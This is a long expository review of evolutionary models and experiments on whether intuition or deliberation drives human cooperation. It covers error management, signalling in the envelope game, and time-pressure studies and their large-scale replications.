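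### Generosity without two processes

If wrongly concluding that an interaction won't be repeated can lead to such a large loss, we may not need the division between intuition and deliberation to explain generosity. *Are Humans Too Generous and Too Punitive* gives the example of a traveller who tips a waiter in a country she doesn't plan to revisit. On Bear and Rand's account, she tips because she hasn't stopped to think. But she might also think about it, conclude that she will almost certainly never return, and tip anyway because there is still a small chance that not tipping would lead to a large loss.

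Delton, Krasnow and colleagues (2011), in *Evolution of direct reciprocity under uncertainty can explain human generosity*, modeled this second possibility five years before Bear and Rand published their model. Their agents play prisoner's dilemmas, some of which last one round while others are repeated. Before choosing, each agent sees a numerical cue that tends to be higher in repeated games. The cues for the two kinds of game overlap, so even an ideal reasoner sometimes misjudges which kind it is in. The agent then either plays tit-for-tat or defects in every round.

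In one set of simulations, the agents formed the best possible beliefs about which game they were in, and evolution could change only what they did with those beliefs. Each simulation began with agents who almost never cooperated when they believed a game was one-shot, which is the right policy according to standard theory. It ran for 10,000 generations of 500 agents.

Selection moved the agents away from defecting whenever they believed a game was one-shot. Half of all interactions were one-shot, and cooperation returned three times what the agent gave up. With moderately informative cues, an agent that believed a game was one-shot had a 16% chance of being wrong. Such agents evolved to cooperate 87% of the time if repeated interactions lasted 5 rounds on average, and 96% of the time if they lasted 10. Clearer cues reduced the chance of error to 7%, but agents that believed a game was one-shot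 still cooperated 47% of the time when repeated interactions averaged 10 rounds.

Suppose b = 3, c = 1, and the partner plays tit-for-tat. Over 5 rounds, a cooperator earns 10 and a defector earns 3, so wrongly defecting reduces the payoff by 7. Wrongly cooperating in a one-shot game reduces it by 1. Cooperating therefore has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of repetition is above one in eight, so a 16% chance is enough. With 10 rounds, wrongly defecting reduces the payoff by 17 and the break-even chance falls to one in eighteen, or just under 6%, so even a 7% chance is enough.

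This reasoning is called error management. When one mistake is much more harmful than another, selection favours agents who often make the less harmful mistake to avoid the more harmful one. Bear and colleagues use the same logic to explain intuitive cooperators. But agents in the model of Delton and colleagues don't have separate fast and slow ways of deciding, and generosity persists even when an agent has carefully concluded that the partner will never return. The model therefore offers a reason why people might keep giving after reflection, which the baseline Bear and Rand model lacks.

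In the first set of simulations, agents had one fixed probability of cooperating when they believed a game was one-shot, however strong that belief was. In a second set, evolution could instead adjust how strong the evidence had to be before an agent defected. These agents defected in only 1% of repeated interactions and cooperated in about 60% of one-shot ones, which implies that they defected only when the cue put the chance of repetition below roughly 8%. Participants in an anonymous experiment are explicitly assured that they will not meet again. Since evidence that strong would make these agents defect, the theory can explain the participants' cooperation only if they don't fully believe the assurance, or if the relevant part of the mind gives it little weight.

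Raihani and Bshary (2015), in *Why humans might help strangers*, describe a more fundamental objection. Delton and colleagues' defectors are unrepentant, because they keep defecting even after it is obvious that the interaction is repeated. Tit-for-tat is unforgiving, because it answers every defection with another. One bad start therefore ruins the whole relationship, which is why wrongly defecting is so harmful to the defector. McNally and Tanner argued that a bad start would matter much less if agents could repent or forgive. When Zefferman simulated such strategies, the advantage of cooperating in apparently one-shot games shrank greatly, and selection sometimes favoured defecting instead.

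The arithmetic supports the critics. Suppose an agent defects in the first round, sees that there is a second, and cooperates from then on. A tit-for-tat partner punishes it once and then cooperates again. In the example, the agent loses at most b − c = 2 by defecting first, however long the relationship lasts. It should now cooperate at the outset only if the chance of repetition is above one in three, and 16% is well below that.

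Delton and colleagues had tested a different change, in which agents sometimes defected by accident and their partners never forgave them. One-shot cooperation still evolved, but this change made relationships more fragile, so the result doesn't answer the criticism that they were already too fragile. Raihani and Bshary think experiments should settle how readily people forgive a partner who begins badly. They also point out a similar asymmetry when people are watched. If an onlooker may spread the news of a selfish act, acting generously later might not restore the person's reputation, so error management could still favour generosity where reputation matters.

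### Waiting to find out

Bear and Rand's model is open to the same criticism. An agent makes a single choice for a whole reciprocal relationship, so it can't play one round to see whether another follows.

Jagau and van Veelen (2016) separated the rounds again and found "waiting" equilibria, in which players learn whether a game is repeated by seeing whether there is a second round, rather than by deliberating. In a simple version, everyone would defect in the first round and cooperate from the second round onwards with partners who do the same. These agents would never give anything away in one-shot games and would bear no deliberation cost, and they would lose only one round of cooperation in each repeated game. A newcomer that cooperated in the first round would lose c and gain nothing, since its partner would still defect in that round.

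Waiting is a bigger problem for the social heuristics hypothesis than mistaken deliberation, which only made agents more generous. Waiting removes one-shot generosity altogether, along with the need for a quick habit or careful thought. But it works only when the later consequences come from the same partner. If they come from bystanders, or if a potential friend leaves after a cold first meeting, an agent loses the later benefits of cooperating while it waits to find out whether there are any. People do wait in some dealings, as when a shopkeeper refuses credit to a new customer but offers it to a regular. Waiting can't explain the dealings in which people are kind at once.

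### When deliberation costs cluster

Jagau and van Veelen's main result concerns the seemingly harmless assumption that deliberation costs are uniformly distributed. Their 2017 article, *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation*, shows that selection can favour dual-process defectors under other distributions. Their earlier summary mentions hump-shaped distributions, such as the normal distribution, in which most costs lie near a typical value.

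The reason lies in the race to the bottom that eliminated these agents in the baseline model. Let F(T) be the share of meetings in which deliberating costs T or less. If everyone uses the threshold T, a partner deliberates with probability F(T), and deliberation is worth p(b − c)F(T). The population can settle only where this equals the threshold itself:

T = p(b − c)F(T).

When costs are uniformly distributed, F(T) is the straight line T/d, so only T = 0 satisfies the equation if p(b − c) is less than d.

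With a hump, F rises slowly at low costs, which are rare, then steeply around the typical cost, and slowly again beyond it. An agent whose threshold is already past the hump can lower its threshold slightly and still deliberate in almost every meeting where it did before. Its partners can still rely on it, so the decline stops at a positive threshold. A threshold at or very near T = 0 also remains stable.

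With b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.2, deliberation might cost about 0.2 in 80% of meetings and about 1 in the other 20%, when the agent is in a hurry. If everyone deliberates only when not in a hurry, a partner cooperates in 80% of reciprocal games, and deliberation is worth 0.2 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.48. This is more than 0.2 but less than 1, so each agent does best by following the same rule. If costs are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.72, the average is still 0.36, but deliberation is worth only five-sixths of the highest cost at which partners deliberate. Agents therefore keep lowering this threshold, and it shrinks to zero.

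In the clustered case, dual-process defectors earn slightly more than intuitive defectors when each makes up half the population. They achieve mutual cooperation in 64% of reciprocal games, even though a population of habitual cooperators would not be stable at p = 0.2, which is below c/b. Once p passes about 0.29, cooperation becomes the better habit even among these agents, and dual-process cooperators can invade. In this example, evolution favors agents who use thought to correct a selfish impulse where lasting relationships are fairly uncommon, and a generous impulse where they are common.

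Changing the distribution of deliberation costs affects the dual-process cooperator less. Its threshold is still c(1 − p), and it is still stable when p exceeds c/b, because neither result depends on the distribution. The distribution affects only how often a cost falls below the threshold, and therefore how many one-shot games the agent detects.

Bear and Rand published a comment on the article in the same issue, according to the Tinbergen Institute's *Article by Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen in Nature Human Behavior* (2017). Rand has since accepted the article's central point. Mosleh and Rand write that dual-process defectors can succeed under other cost distributions, and Bear and colleagues list the uniform distribution among the limitations of their model. Clustered costs seem more realistic, since most everyday decisions take a few moments of thought and only some come at a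 very bad time. The claim that selection never favours deliberation that increases cooperation should therefore be dropped as a general result.

The effects of deliberation under each strategy are as follows.

| Strategy | Conditions that help it evolve | Effect of deliberation in one-shot games | Effect of deliberation in reciprocal games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intuitive defector | Reciprocal games rare | Never deliberates | Never deliberates |
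| Intuitive cooperator | Reciprocal games common, deliberation often wrong | Never deliberates | Never deliberates |
| Dual-process cooperator | Reciprocal games common | Lowers cooperation | None, apart from mistakes |
| Dual-process attender | Intuition partly recognises the game | Lowers cooperation | Raises cooperation |
| Dual-process defector | Deliberation costs cluster | None, since it defects either way | Raises cooperation |

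Deliberation makes none of these agents more generous to a stranger. The dual-process defector fits the self-control account only in reciprocal games, where restraint protects a valuable relationship. An experiment in which deliberation clearly increased giving in one-shot games would count against all five strategies.

### Partners who think at the same time

The equation for dual-process defectors also assumes that the two players' costs of thinking are independent. In practice, partners may share a situation, such as a deadline that rushes them both, or people who are similarly inclined to deliberate may tend to meet. Deliberating agents then meet each other more often than they would by chance, a pattern that Bilancini, Boncinelli and Vicario (2023) call *assortativity in cognition* in their paper of that title.

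Suppose both players always face the same cost of deliberation. When that cost is just below their common threshold, both deliberate, so deliberating is worth the full p(b − c) to each. As long as the threshold is below that amount, neither agent gains by lowering its own threshold slightly. Thresholds therefore never start to fall, even if costs are uniformly distributed. Bear and Rand's case against the dual-process defector thus depends on costs being independent between players as well as uniformly distributed.

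In Bilancini and colleagues' model, each agent relies on intuition with a fixed probability instead of choosing how much to deliberate. Agents learn by remembering their payoffs from cooperating and defecting. When they deliberate, they cooperate in reciprocal games and defect in one-shot games. In the simulations, intuition became more cooperative when partners more often used the same mode of thought as each other, and when agents deliberated more often.

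The payoffs may explain this. When two deliberating agents meet in a reciprocal game, both cooperate and do well, and the memory of that success later guides their intuition. When a deliberating agent meets an intuitive cooperator in a one-shot game, it earns b by defecting, and both learn that defecting is profitable. Matching agents by their mode of thought makes the second kind of meeting rarer. In Bilancini and colleagues' model, a cooperative habit therefore comes partly from earlier deliberation, whereas in Bear and Rand's model deliberation only restrains the habit.

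The effect was largest when reciprocal games were not very common and agents seldom deliberated. In that range, deliberating agents could cooperate more than intuitive ones, on average across both kinds of game, if partners' modes of thought were unrelated, and less if they were closely matched. In a variant with two one-shot dilemmas, where the selfish action in one was the generous action in the other, matching raised total payoffs when agents deliberated often and lowered them when agents relied mostly on intuition.

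### Networks

In Mosleh and Rand's network simulations, reducing the number of neighbours had the same effects as increasing assortment. When agents had fewer than b/c neighbours, which was 4 in these simulations, selection favoured cooperation at every value of p. Agents with few neighbours were also more likely to cooperate in one-shot games after deliberating. Rings, random graphs, small-world networks and networks with a few highly connected agents gave very similar results, so the number of connections seems to matter more than their arrangement.

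These effects depend on how agents change their behaviour. In Mosleh and Rand's model, agents copy successful neighbours, which is how clusters form. In *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning*, agents instead compare their own payoffs from cooperating and defecting, and from thinking and not thinking, and shift a little towards whichever did better. Dual-process cooperation still replaces intuitive defection as p rises. But having fewer neighbours now makes cooperation harder to establish, and with only two neighbours the switch happens at a p above one half.

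The paper leaves the reason for this reversal to future research. Part of the reason may be that agents who learn only from their own payoffs don't spread a strategy to their neighbours, and so lose the protection of clusters. These agents also accepted deliberation costs about twice as high as Mosleh and Rand's agents did. The paper attributes this to the learning rule, but its model also differs in giving everyone in a given round the same deliberation cost. If shared costs help to sustain deliberation, as the argument above suggests, they may account for some of the difference. In the published payoffs for the repeated game, a defector earns b against a cooperator, which would remove any reason to cooperate. This is probably a misprint, since the simulated agents did learn to cooperate.

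In *Coevolution between the cost of decision and the strategy*, Ohdaira (2019) made the cost of deciding a permanent trait that agents copy along with their strategy. Adding this cost raised the share of cooperators from 77% to 91% on a regular network but lowered it from 42% to 33% on a random network. Ohdaira's agents always play the same dilemma and can't use thought to recognise a different one, so the model is relevant to the cost of slow decisions but not to what deliberation accomplishes.

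### Recent models of costly reasoning

Newer work keeps the split between intuition and costly deliberation but changes what agents deliberate about. In *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (2025), players can send a non-binding signal of cooperative intent before they choose. Two strategies are intuitive and carry no reasoning cost: always signalling and cooperating, and never signalling and always defecting. All the others carry a cost, including signalling and then cooperating only with partners who have also signalled. When this cost is very high, the strategies that carry it disappear and only unconditional cooperators and defectors remain. *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system* (2026) uses the same division between intuitive and deliberative strategies.

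Agents in these models deliberate in order to respond to their partner's signal, whereas Bear and Rand's agents deliberate to learn whether the game will be repeated. A deliberating agent can therefore defect against partners who stay silent and still cooperate with those who signal, even in a one-shot game. In the simulations of *Network reciprocity turns cheap talk into a force for cooperation* (2025), signals alone could not sustain cooperation in one-shot games between randomly matched strangers. Cooperation peaked when deliberating reduced an agent's payoff by a moderate amount. In that range, the strategies kept replacing one another in cycles.

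## When others can see whether someone deliberated

In Bear and Rand's model, a partner never learns whether an agent deliberated, so the only reason to skip deliberation is to avoid the payoff penalty for it. In real life, people can often tell. A colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who first asks how many pages it has, even if both do the work. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, use this example to argue that people have a second reason to cooperate without calculating, which is that others prefer partners who don't calculate.

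### The envelope game

A helper and a partner play a series of rounds. At the start of each round the helper receives a sealed envelope that contains the size of her temptation to defect this time. The temptation is low with probability q, which is more than one half, and otherwise high. She may open the envelope or leave it shut, and then she cooperates or defects. The partner sees whether she looked and what she did, and either leaves or stays. If he stays, another round follows with probability w. The payoffs in each round are:

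| | Helper receives | Partner receives |
|---|---|---|
| Helper cooperates | g | b |
| Helper defects, low temptation | L | −h |
| Helper defects, high temptation | H | −h |

Because H > L > g, defecting always gives the helper more in the current round. Hoffman and colleagues also assume that qb < (1 − q)h, so a helper who cooperates only when the temptation is low is worse for the partner than no helper at all.

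Suppose g = 1, L = 2, H = 12, b = 1, h = 6, and both q and w are 0.8. A relationship that neither player ends lasts five rounds on average. The helper's total payoff depends on what makes the partner leave:

| Helper's strategy | Partner leaves if she looks or defects | Partner leaves only if she defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate without looking | 5 | 5 |
| Look, and always cooperate | 1 | 5 |
| Look, and cooperate only when the temptation is low | 3.2 | 8.9 |
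| Always defect | 4 | 4 |

If the partner stays even when the helper looks, she does best by opening every envelope and defecting when the temptation is high. The partner then loses about 1.1 on average, so he would rather not deal with her. If he leaves as soon as she looks, she does best by keeping the envelope shut and cooperating every time, and both earn 5.

A helper who has looked will lose her partner whatever she does next, so she may as well defect. She therefore compares the whole relationship with one defection of average size, and not looking is an equilibrium when

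g/(1 − w) ≥ qL + (1 − q)H.

In the example this is 5 against 4. A helper who can look without losing her partner will cooperate every time only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the largest temptation, g/(1 − w) ≥ H. That condition fails here, because the relationship is worth 5 and the largest temptation is 12. With the other numbers fixed, steady cooperation depends on the helper not looking when w is between 0.75 and about 0.92. Below that range, steady cooperation is not an equilibrium whether or not she looks, and above it her partner has no reason to care whether she looks. Hoffman and colleagues give the case of a business partner who would lose far more by ending a valuable partnership than he could gain by cheating, so it doesn't matter whether he calculates.

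If helpers look even occasionally, a partner does better by paying attention to whether they look. She therefore has reason to leave a helper who looked and then cooperated, even though he has done her no harm. In the example, a helper who cooperates selectively gets 0.4 from a partner who leaves at the first look and 1.1 from one who waits for a defection.

Hoffman and colleagues also simulated populations of helpers and partners in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs. Some runs ended with helpers who never looked. Their partners were a mixture of those who would leave if the helper looked and those who would leave only if the helper defected, because the two kinds earn the same when nobody looks. With the numbers above, at least 68% of the partners must be the kind who would leave after a look. Other runs ended in universal defection, which is an equilibrium for any payoffs.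 *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) makes the same argument for a game without repetition.

### Helping people who cannot repay

In a variant of the game, the helper who looks learns how likely another round is, which is close to what Bear and Rand's agents deliberate to find out. Someone who never checks whether she will meet a person again shows everyone else that she would help them even if they could not repay her. She will help some strangers and get nothing back, but the trust of people who do meet her again makes up for what she loses.

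If this is right, people should reward help more when the helper believed that nobody could return it. Hoffman and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which participants cooperated more with people who had helped a third party under that belief. They also think the model allows for authentic altruists, who consider only the good they do for others, which is relevant to Myrseth and Wollbrant's complaint that evolutionary models leave altruists out. In the envelope game, a helper who doesn't care what she loses by helping can do better than a calculating one, provided that others can recognise her.

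### Whether people calculate less when watched

Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, tested the idea in two online experiments. Participants first decided whether to pay to help someone. In one experiment they could check the exact cost before deciding, and in the other the researchers timed their decisions. An observer then decided how much money to entrust to the participant. Some observers learned how the participant had decided, while others learned only the decision. Participants calculated less when observers could see how they decided. Observers trusted uncalculating helpers more, and those helpers returned more of the money.

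A later attempt to replicate the work failed, as recorded in the FORRT replication atlas entry *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024) repeated 26 online experiments in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, and this paper was one of two they chose at random. They used a sample of 1,826, compared with 735 for the original result. They tested only one result from each paper, so the failed replication doesn't settle whether this paper's other results hold.

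Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran five preregistered experiments, each with 1,306 pairs of British participants. In the experiment closest to the original, a participant with 10 pence read about a player who had trusted someone with all her money and got nothing back. The participant could pay to give this victim 15 pence. They knew only that this would cost between 0 and 10 pence, unless they chose to check the price, which was 5 pence. Then an observer, who also had 10 pence, could send the participant any part of it. The experimenters tripled whatever the observer sent, and the participant decided what share to return.

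78% of participants checked when observers could not see whether they did, compared with 69% when observers could. Helpers who had not checked returned 48.7% of what they received, compared with 43.5% for helpers who had, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. Both results agree with those of Jordan and colleagues.

The evidence that observers put more trust in helpers who had not checked the price is weaker. Observers sent 63.4% of their money to these helpers and 60.6% to those who had checked, a difference that could be due to chance. A Bayesian analysis favoured a real difference, and the gap was wider, at 68.3% against 62.7%, among the observers who had understood the instructions best. But observers hardly needed to know whether a helper had checked, because trusting either kind was profitable on average. Each penny sent brought back about 1.5 pence from helpers who had not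 checked and about 1.3 from those who had, but at most 0.6 from people who had refused to help. Observers seem to have understood this, since they sent non-helpers less than a third of their money whether or not the non-helpers had checked.

Helpers gained less than half a penny by not checking the price (3% of 10 pence, tripled and then shared with the observer). This may be why most participants checked even when observers could see them.

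Engeler and Raihani also let participants pay to punish the player who had kept the victim's money. Participants again checked the price less often when observers could see them (54% against 67%). But observers trusted uncalculating punishers no more than calculating ones, and the uncalculating punishers did not return significantly more. People may avoid looking calculating because they have a general sense that it looks bad, even when it doesn't affect anyone's opinion of them.

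Hoffman and colleagues think that people object to calculation only when someone is calculating what they themselves stand to lose. For example, voters would like a politician to weigh the casualties before a war but not his chances of re-election. Engeler and Raihani tested a similar idea by fixing the price of helping or punishing and hiding the effect on the recipient. Observers sent a little more to punishers who had checked how much harm they would do and a little less to helpers who had checked how much good they would do, but both differences could have been due to chance.

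### How observers judge fast and slow cooperators

Most people don't announce that they are working out what they would lose by cooperating, so observers have to rely on outward signs such as questions and hesitation. Hoffman and colleagues cite a study in which readers thought better of people who returned a lost wallet immediately than of people who hesitated first. Evans and Rand report the same pattern in economic games, where observers see fast cooperators as more trustworthy and slow ones as conflicted.

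Observers who learn how long a choice took, but not what it was, expect a fast choice to be extreme. That could mean giving everything or giving nothing, so speed alone does not suggest kindness. Fast choices are in fact more extreme, and observers' own choices become more extreme in response. But observers draw no such conclusion when a time limit explains the speed, since a fast decision is informative about a person's character only if the person was free to take longer.

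Observers do not always admire fast decisions. In Engeler and Raihani's experiments, they sent slightly more money to slow punishers than to fast ones, although the difference was not significant. Someone who hesitates before helping is probably thinking about what he would give up, while someone who hesitates before punishing may be worried about being unfair.

### Saving effort and earning trust

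The two explanations of uncalculating cooperation differ in what would make people start calculating. If thinking took no effort, a dual-process cooperator would deliberate in every meeting, whether or not anyone was watching. A helper in the envelope game leaves the envelope shut even when opening it takes no effort, but only if her partner would notice her opening it.

Hoffman and colleagues offer their account as an addition to the social heuristics hypothesis. They derive two predictions that the hypothesis would not make by itself. First, observers should trust intuitive cooperators more than reflective ones. Second, people should decide intuitively about cooperation more often than about other things that are just as reliably worthwhile, such as taking a familiar route to work. If people skipped deliberation only to save effort, they would skip it equally often for both kinds of decision.

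Engeler and Raihani's figures suggest that neither motive fully explains why people don't check the price. Being watched lowered the share who checked by nine percentage points, which saving effort can't explain. But 22% did not check even when nobody could see, when they had no one to impress and checking took hardly any effort. Some of them may have been willing to help at any price up to 10 pence, and others may have been following a habit of not asking that they formed in daily life.

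The signalling account also needs such a habit to explain generosity in anonymous experiments, where no future partner sees how anyone decides. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that people have learned or evolved not to consider who is watching. This is another spillover argument, but here people carry over a reluctance to ask what they stand to gain.

### Emotions as commitment devices

Robert Frank had proposed a related idea in his 1988 book *Passions Within Reason*. Someone in love treats a partner well even when a better prospect appears, and others can see that the feeling is genuine. The emotion commits the person in love in advance, so others can safely rely on that person in ways they could not rely on someone who calculates. Critics replied that selection could favour someone who is sincerely in love today and defects tomorrow.

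Hoffman and colleagues think their model avoids this objection because it requires only that people can't hide it when they weigh their options, not that their present feelings commit them to how they act later. If a lover starts comparing her partner with other prospects, her partner can tell and respond then. The model also implies that people fall out of love when their prospects change permanently, as after an unexpected success, but not over a single temptation. The evidence so far is consistent with both theories.

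Both theories face the problem of faked signals. A defector who could imitate the signs of sincerity would be trusted like a cooperator and then defect at the best moment. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that a signal is honest when sending it is worthwhile only for honest senders, because they lose less by sending it or gain more from it. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* describes how Frank and the economist Jack Hirshleifer tried to meet this condition. In their account, the emotion that makes someone generous also produces the visible display, which is hard to fake without the emotion. But if faking it is hard rather than impossible, selection favours any defector who manages it. The paper's title also suggests that a short conversation is not enough to tell who will defect.

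Cooperation in the envelope game can survive even if the partner misses some of the helper's looks. With the numbers used earlier, and if the helper can't tell whether he has noticed, looking is still a losing strategy as long as he notices at least 44% of the time. False alarms do more damage. If he leaves by mistake in more than about 6% of the rounds in which she did not look, the relationship becomes too short to be worth protecting, and she does better to defect at once. Hesitation is an unreliable sign of looking because people also hesitate when they are tired or distracted, so a partner who left at every pause would destroy cooperation.

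People also sometimes can't avoid knowing how much they could gain by defecting. A cashier who gets a large banknote by mistake, for example, can see what it is worth. In such cases a person can only refuse to dwell on the gain, which is harder for others to verify than a decision not to ask how large it is.

### Strategic ignorance in the dual-process model

Jagau and van Veelen added this idea to Bear and Rand's framework by letting each player observe whether the other deliberates, so that a player can choose not to deliberate for strategic reasons (Jagau's summary in the Tinbergen Institute's *PhD Lunch Seminars Amsterdam*, 2016). *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* calls this strategic ignorance and treats it as one of several ways agents can combine intuition with deliberation.

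In the earlier baseline example with b = 4, c = 1 and p = 0.5, dual-process cooperators earn less than the 3 per meeting that they would earn if none of them deliberated. If agents could see each other deliberate and cooperated only with those who did not, an agent that cooperated without deliberating would earn 3. One that deliberated would learn which game it was in, but its partner would defect and it would earn nothing, so deliberation would not be worthwhile even if it were free. An agent that defected without deliberating would earn 2, by exploiting its partners in one-shot games. In general, cooperating without deliberation earns more than defecting without it when p is greater than c/b, the same condition that makes the cooperative habit stable in the baseline model.

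This equilibrium is more fragile than the one in the envelope game, where the partner has a good reason to leave a helper who looks, because a selective cooperator harms him on average. Here, if a known deliberator cooperates in reciprocal games, an agent that cooperates with it by intuition gains pb − c on average, which is 1 in the example and positive whenever p is above c/b. Agents therefore have a reason to shun deliberators only if they expect them to defect in reciprocal games too. That expectation can sustain itself, because deliberators who expect to meet defection gain nothing by cooperating, but the payoffs do not make it necessary. Partners would have a firmer reason to avoid deliberators if the model had larger losses from being exploited, as in the envelope game, where the partner gains 1 from each act of help and loses 6 from each betrayal.

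## Time-pressure experiments and their replications

Researchers have mostly tested the social heuristics hypothesis by rushing some participants, making others wait, and comparing how much the two groups give. They use anonymous games in which nobody can see whether a player stops to think.

### The 2012 experiments

Rand, Greene and Nowak reported ten studies in their 2012 *Nature* paper, *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed*. In one of them, 680 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, played a four-person public goods game with 40 cents each. After reading the rules, half had to choose within 10 seconds, and the other half had to think for at least 10 seconds first. Among those who kept to their limit, the rushed group took 7 seconds on average and the other group took 35. The rushed participants gave more than those who had to wait.

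The result was the same in a laboratory experiment with 211 college students, who had $4 each instead of 40 cents. Among students who kept to their time limit, those who were rushed gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money than those who waited.

A third experiment, with 343 participants, used a writing task instead of time pressure. Some participants wrote a paragraph about a time when their intuition had served them well or careful reasoning had served them badly, while others wrote about the reverse. Those whose paragraph favoured intuition then gave more.

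*Spontaneous Giving under Structural Inequality* (2015) describes a similar result with the same writing task, in a game with players in unequal positions. The 119 people who wrote in favour of intuition gave 45% of their money on average, and the 127 who wrote in favour of reflection gave 35%. The gap is about as large as its margin of error. It came largely from people who had just recalled careful reasoning going wrong. They gave 50%, while those who had recalled a good intuition gave 41%. Perhaps the exercise made people distrust careful reasoning more than it made them rely on intuition.

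The two time-pressure experiments had a more serious problem. About half of the rushed participants missed the deadline, and Rand, Greene and Nowak left them out of the comparison. Including everyone shrinks the gap in the laboratory experiment from 15.3 percentage points to 8.6, with the rushed students giving 49.4% and the others 40.8%. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true differences that fit the data) then runs from −1.8 to 19 points, which includes zero.

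### How dropping late answers can create an effect

Random assignment makes the two groups alike at the start, so any later difference must come from the time limit or from chance. Dropping people because of how they behaved undoes this.

Suppose that half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, that the other half decide slowly and give 50%, and that the deadline changes nobody's choice. The rushed group and the waiting group then both give 60% on average. But the slow people in the rushed group miss the deadline, and once the experimenter drops them, that group's average rises to 70%. The waiting group's average stays at 60%, because it keeps its slow people and its fast people can easily wait 10 seconds. Dropping the slow people therefore makes the deadline appear to raise giving by 10 points.

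The example is realistic because people who chose to decide quickly did give more in the 2012 data. The remedy is an intent-to-treat analysis, which compares everyone assigned to each condition, including those who broke the time limit. This analysis can understate the effect of hurrying, since some people in the rushed group did not hurry. If nobody obeyed the time limits, the two groups would behave alike and the analysis would show no effect, even if real haste would have changed their choices.

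In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered*, Tinghög, Andersson, Bonn and colleagues (2013) concluded that this kind of selection had produced the original result. They ran five experiments with about 2,500 people in three countries, and none confirmed that time pressure increases cooperation.

*Rand et al. reply* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2013) reanalysed the two time-pressure experiments from 2012 and argued that the effect was not an artefact. It also cited an aggregate of fifteen studies with 6,910 decisions. The two sides disagreed less about the data than the exchange suggests, because when late answers are included, neither experiment shows a significant difference alone, but the two combined do.

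### Faster decisions and inexperienced players

In *Does Intuition Cause Cooperation?*, Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester (2014) failed to reproduce the effect of time pressure on contributions with workers on Mechanical Turk, and tried to find out why. In their first experiment, they varied whether participants played with people or with computers that contributed at random, and whether participants knew what the other players had contributed. If the habit of cooperating comes from dealing with people, time pressure should raise contributions only when the partners are human.

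Rushed participants gave slightly more than the others in three of the four versions, including both versions with computers, but no difference was significant. In the version closest to the original, with human partners and unknown contributions, rushed participants gave 20.8 cents and the others gave 17.1. This gap of 9 percentage points is close to the 8.6 points in the 2012 laboratory experiment with everyone counted. But the two groups had only 33 and 35 people, so the margin of error was about 15 points either way, and the null result is weak evidence against the original.

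Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester had explained the payoff rule and worked through an example, which might have made all the participants reflect. They therefore ran three more experiments with the original instructions, each closer to the original procedure than the last. In the first, participants typed their contribution into a box, and the rushed group gave the same as the others. In the second, participants used a slider, as in the 2012 study, and the rushed group gave 1.9 cents less. In the third, participants in the waiting group also had to keep track of the time themselves, and the rushed group gave 2.4 cents more.

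A common objection to time-pressure experiments is that a ten-second deadline leaves people time to think. Myrseth and Wollbrant (2017), in *Cognitive foundations of cooperation revisited*, re-examined the data of Rand and his co-authors and found that the vast majority of choices took more than four seconds, even under time pressure. They argued that being faster than another group doesn't make such slow choices intuitive. In Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester's first three experiments, the median rushed choice took only 3.0 to 3.7 seconds, and in the first, only three people missed the deadline. If ten-second deadlines fail only because they leave time to think, an effect should have been easier to see in these experiments.

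Another explanation for the failures was that Mechanical Turk workers had played these games so often that they had learned to keep the money. In an April 2013 survey, the median worker in the United States reported taking part in 10 public goods games. One of the 2012 priming experiments was consistent with this explanation, since the writing task changed contributions only among people who had never taken part in such a study.

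Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester tested this by repeating their last experiment with newcomers only. The rushed newcomers gave 19.4 cents and the others 21.7, the opposite of what the explanation predicts. However, only 74 people remained after exclusions, so the margin of error was about 18 percentage points.

Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also doubt that a single laboratory game could undo a habit built up over a lifetime. A defender could answer that one game may be enough to teach a person to recognise the next one, while the habit survives everywhere else. They are more worried by a different defence, that supposed newcomers lie about their experience. If a defender assumes that newcomers who show the effect are honest and those who don't are lying, no result could count against the theory.

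Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester made eight comparisons and describe the combined effect as slightly negative. But the means and standard deviations they report give a slightly positive effect of about 1 cent in 40, or 2.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly −3 to 8. Neither estimate can be distinguished from zero, though the data don't exclude a modest effect. Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester also followed the original practice of dropping late answers, which should have favoured the hypothesis if people who answer quickly are more generous.

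Cone and Rand reasoned that describing the game in a new way might make it less familiar to experienced workers. Half of their 751 participants read the usual text about a common project, and the other half read that they were competing against three opponents, with identical payoffs. Although 36% of the rushed participants missed the deadline and 17% of the others answered too early, Cone and Rand included everyone in the analysis.

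Time pressure raised giving in the competition and made no significant difference in the common project. This is hard to explain if people have one habit for teamwork and another for contests, because rushing should then have made competitors more selfish. Cone and Rand conclude that people have a general habit of cooperating and that the unfamiliar wording let this habit influence their choices again. But they varied the wording, not the participants' experience, so the role of novelty remains an inference. If novelty explains the result, inexperienced people should show the effect with the usual wording too.

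### The replication in 21 laboratories

The largest test, by Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues (2017) in *Registered Replication Report*, combined 21 repetitions of the 2012 laboratory experiment from 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Every laboratory registered its plan in advance and used the same script, translated where necessary. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the protocol. At his suggestion, the decision screen showed a timer, which the original had lacked. The participants were students aged 18 to 34, and the organisers encouraged laboratories to recruit people with little experience of psychology studies.

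When all participants were included, the rushed students gave 0.37 percentage points less than the students who had to wait. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.6 to 1.9 points. Results in single laboratories ranged from −9.4 to 7.9 points, about as much variation as chance would produce, so there is no sign that the effect exists only in some countries.

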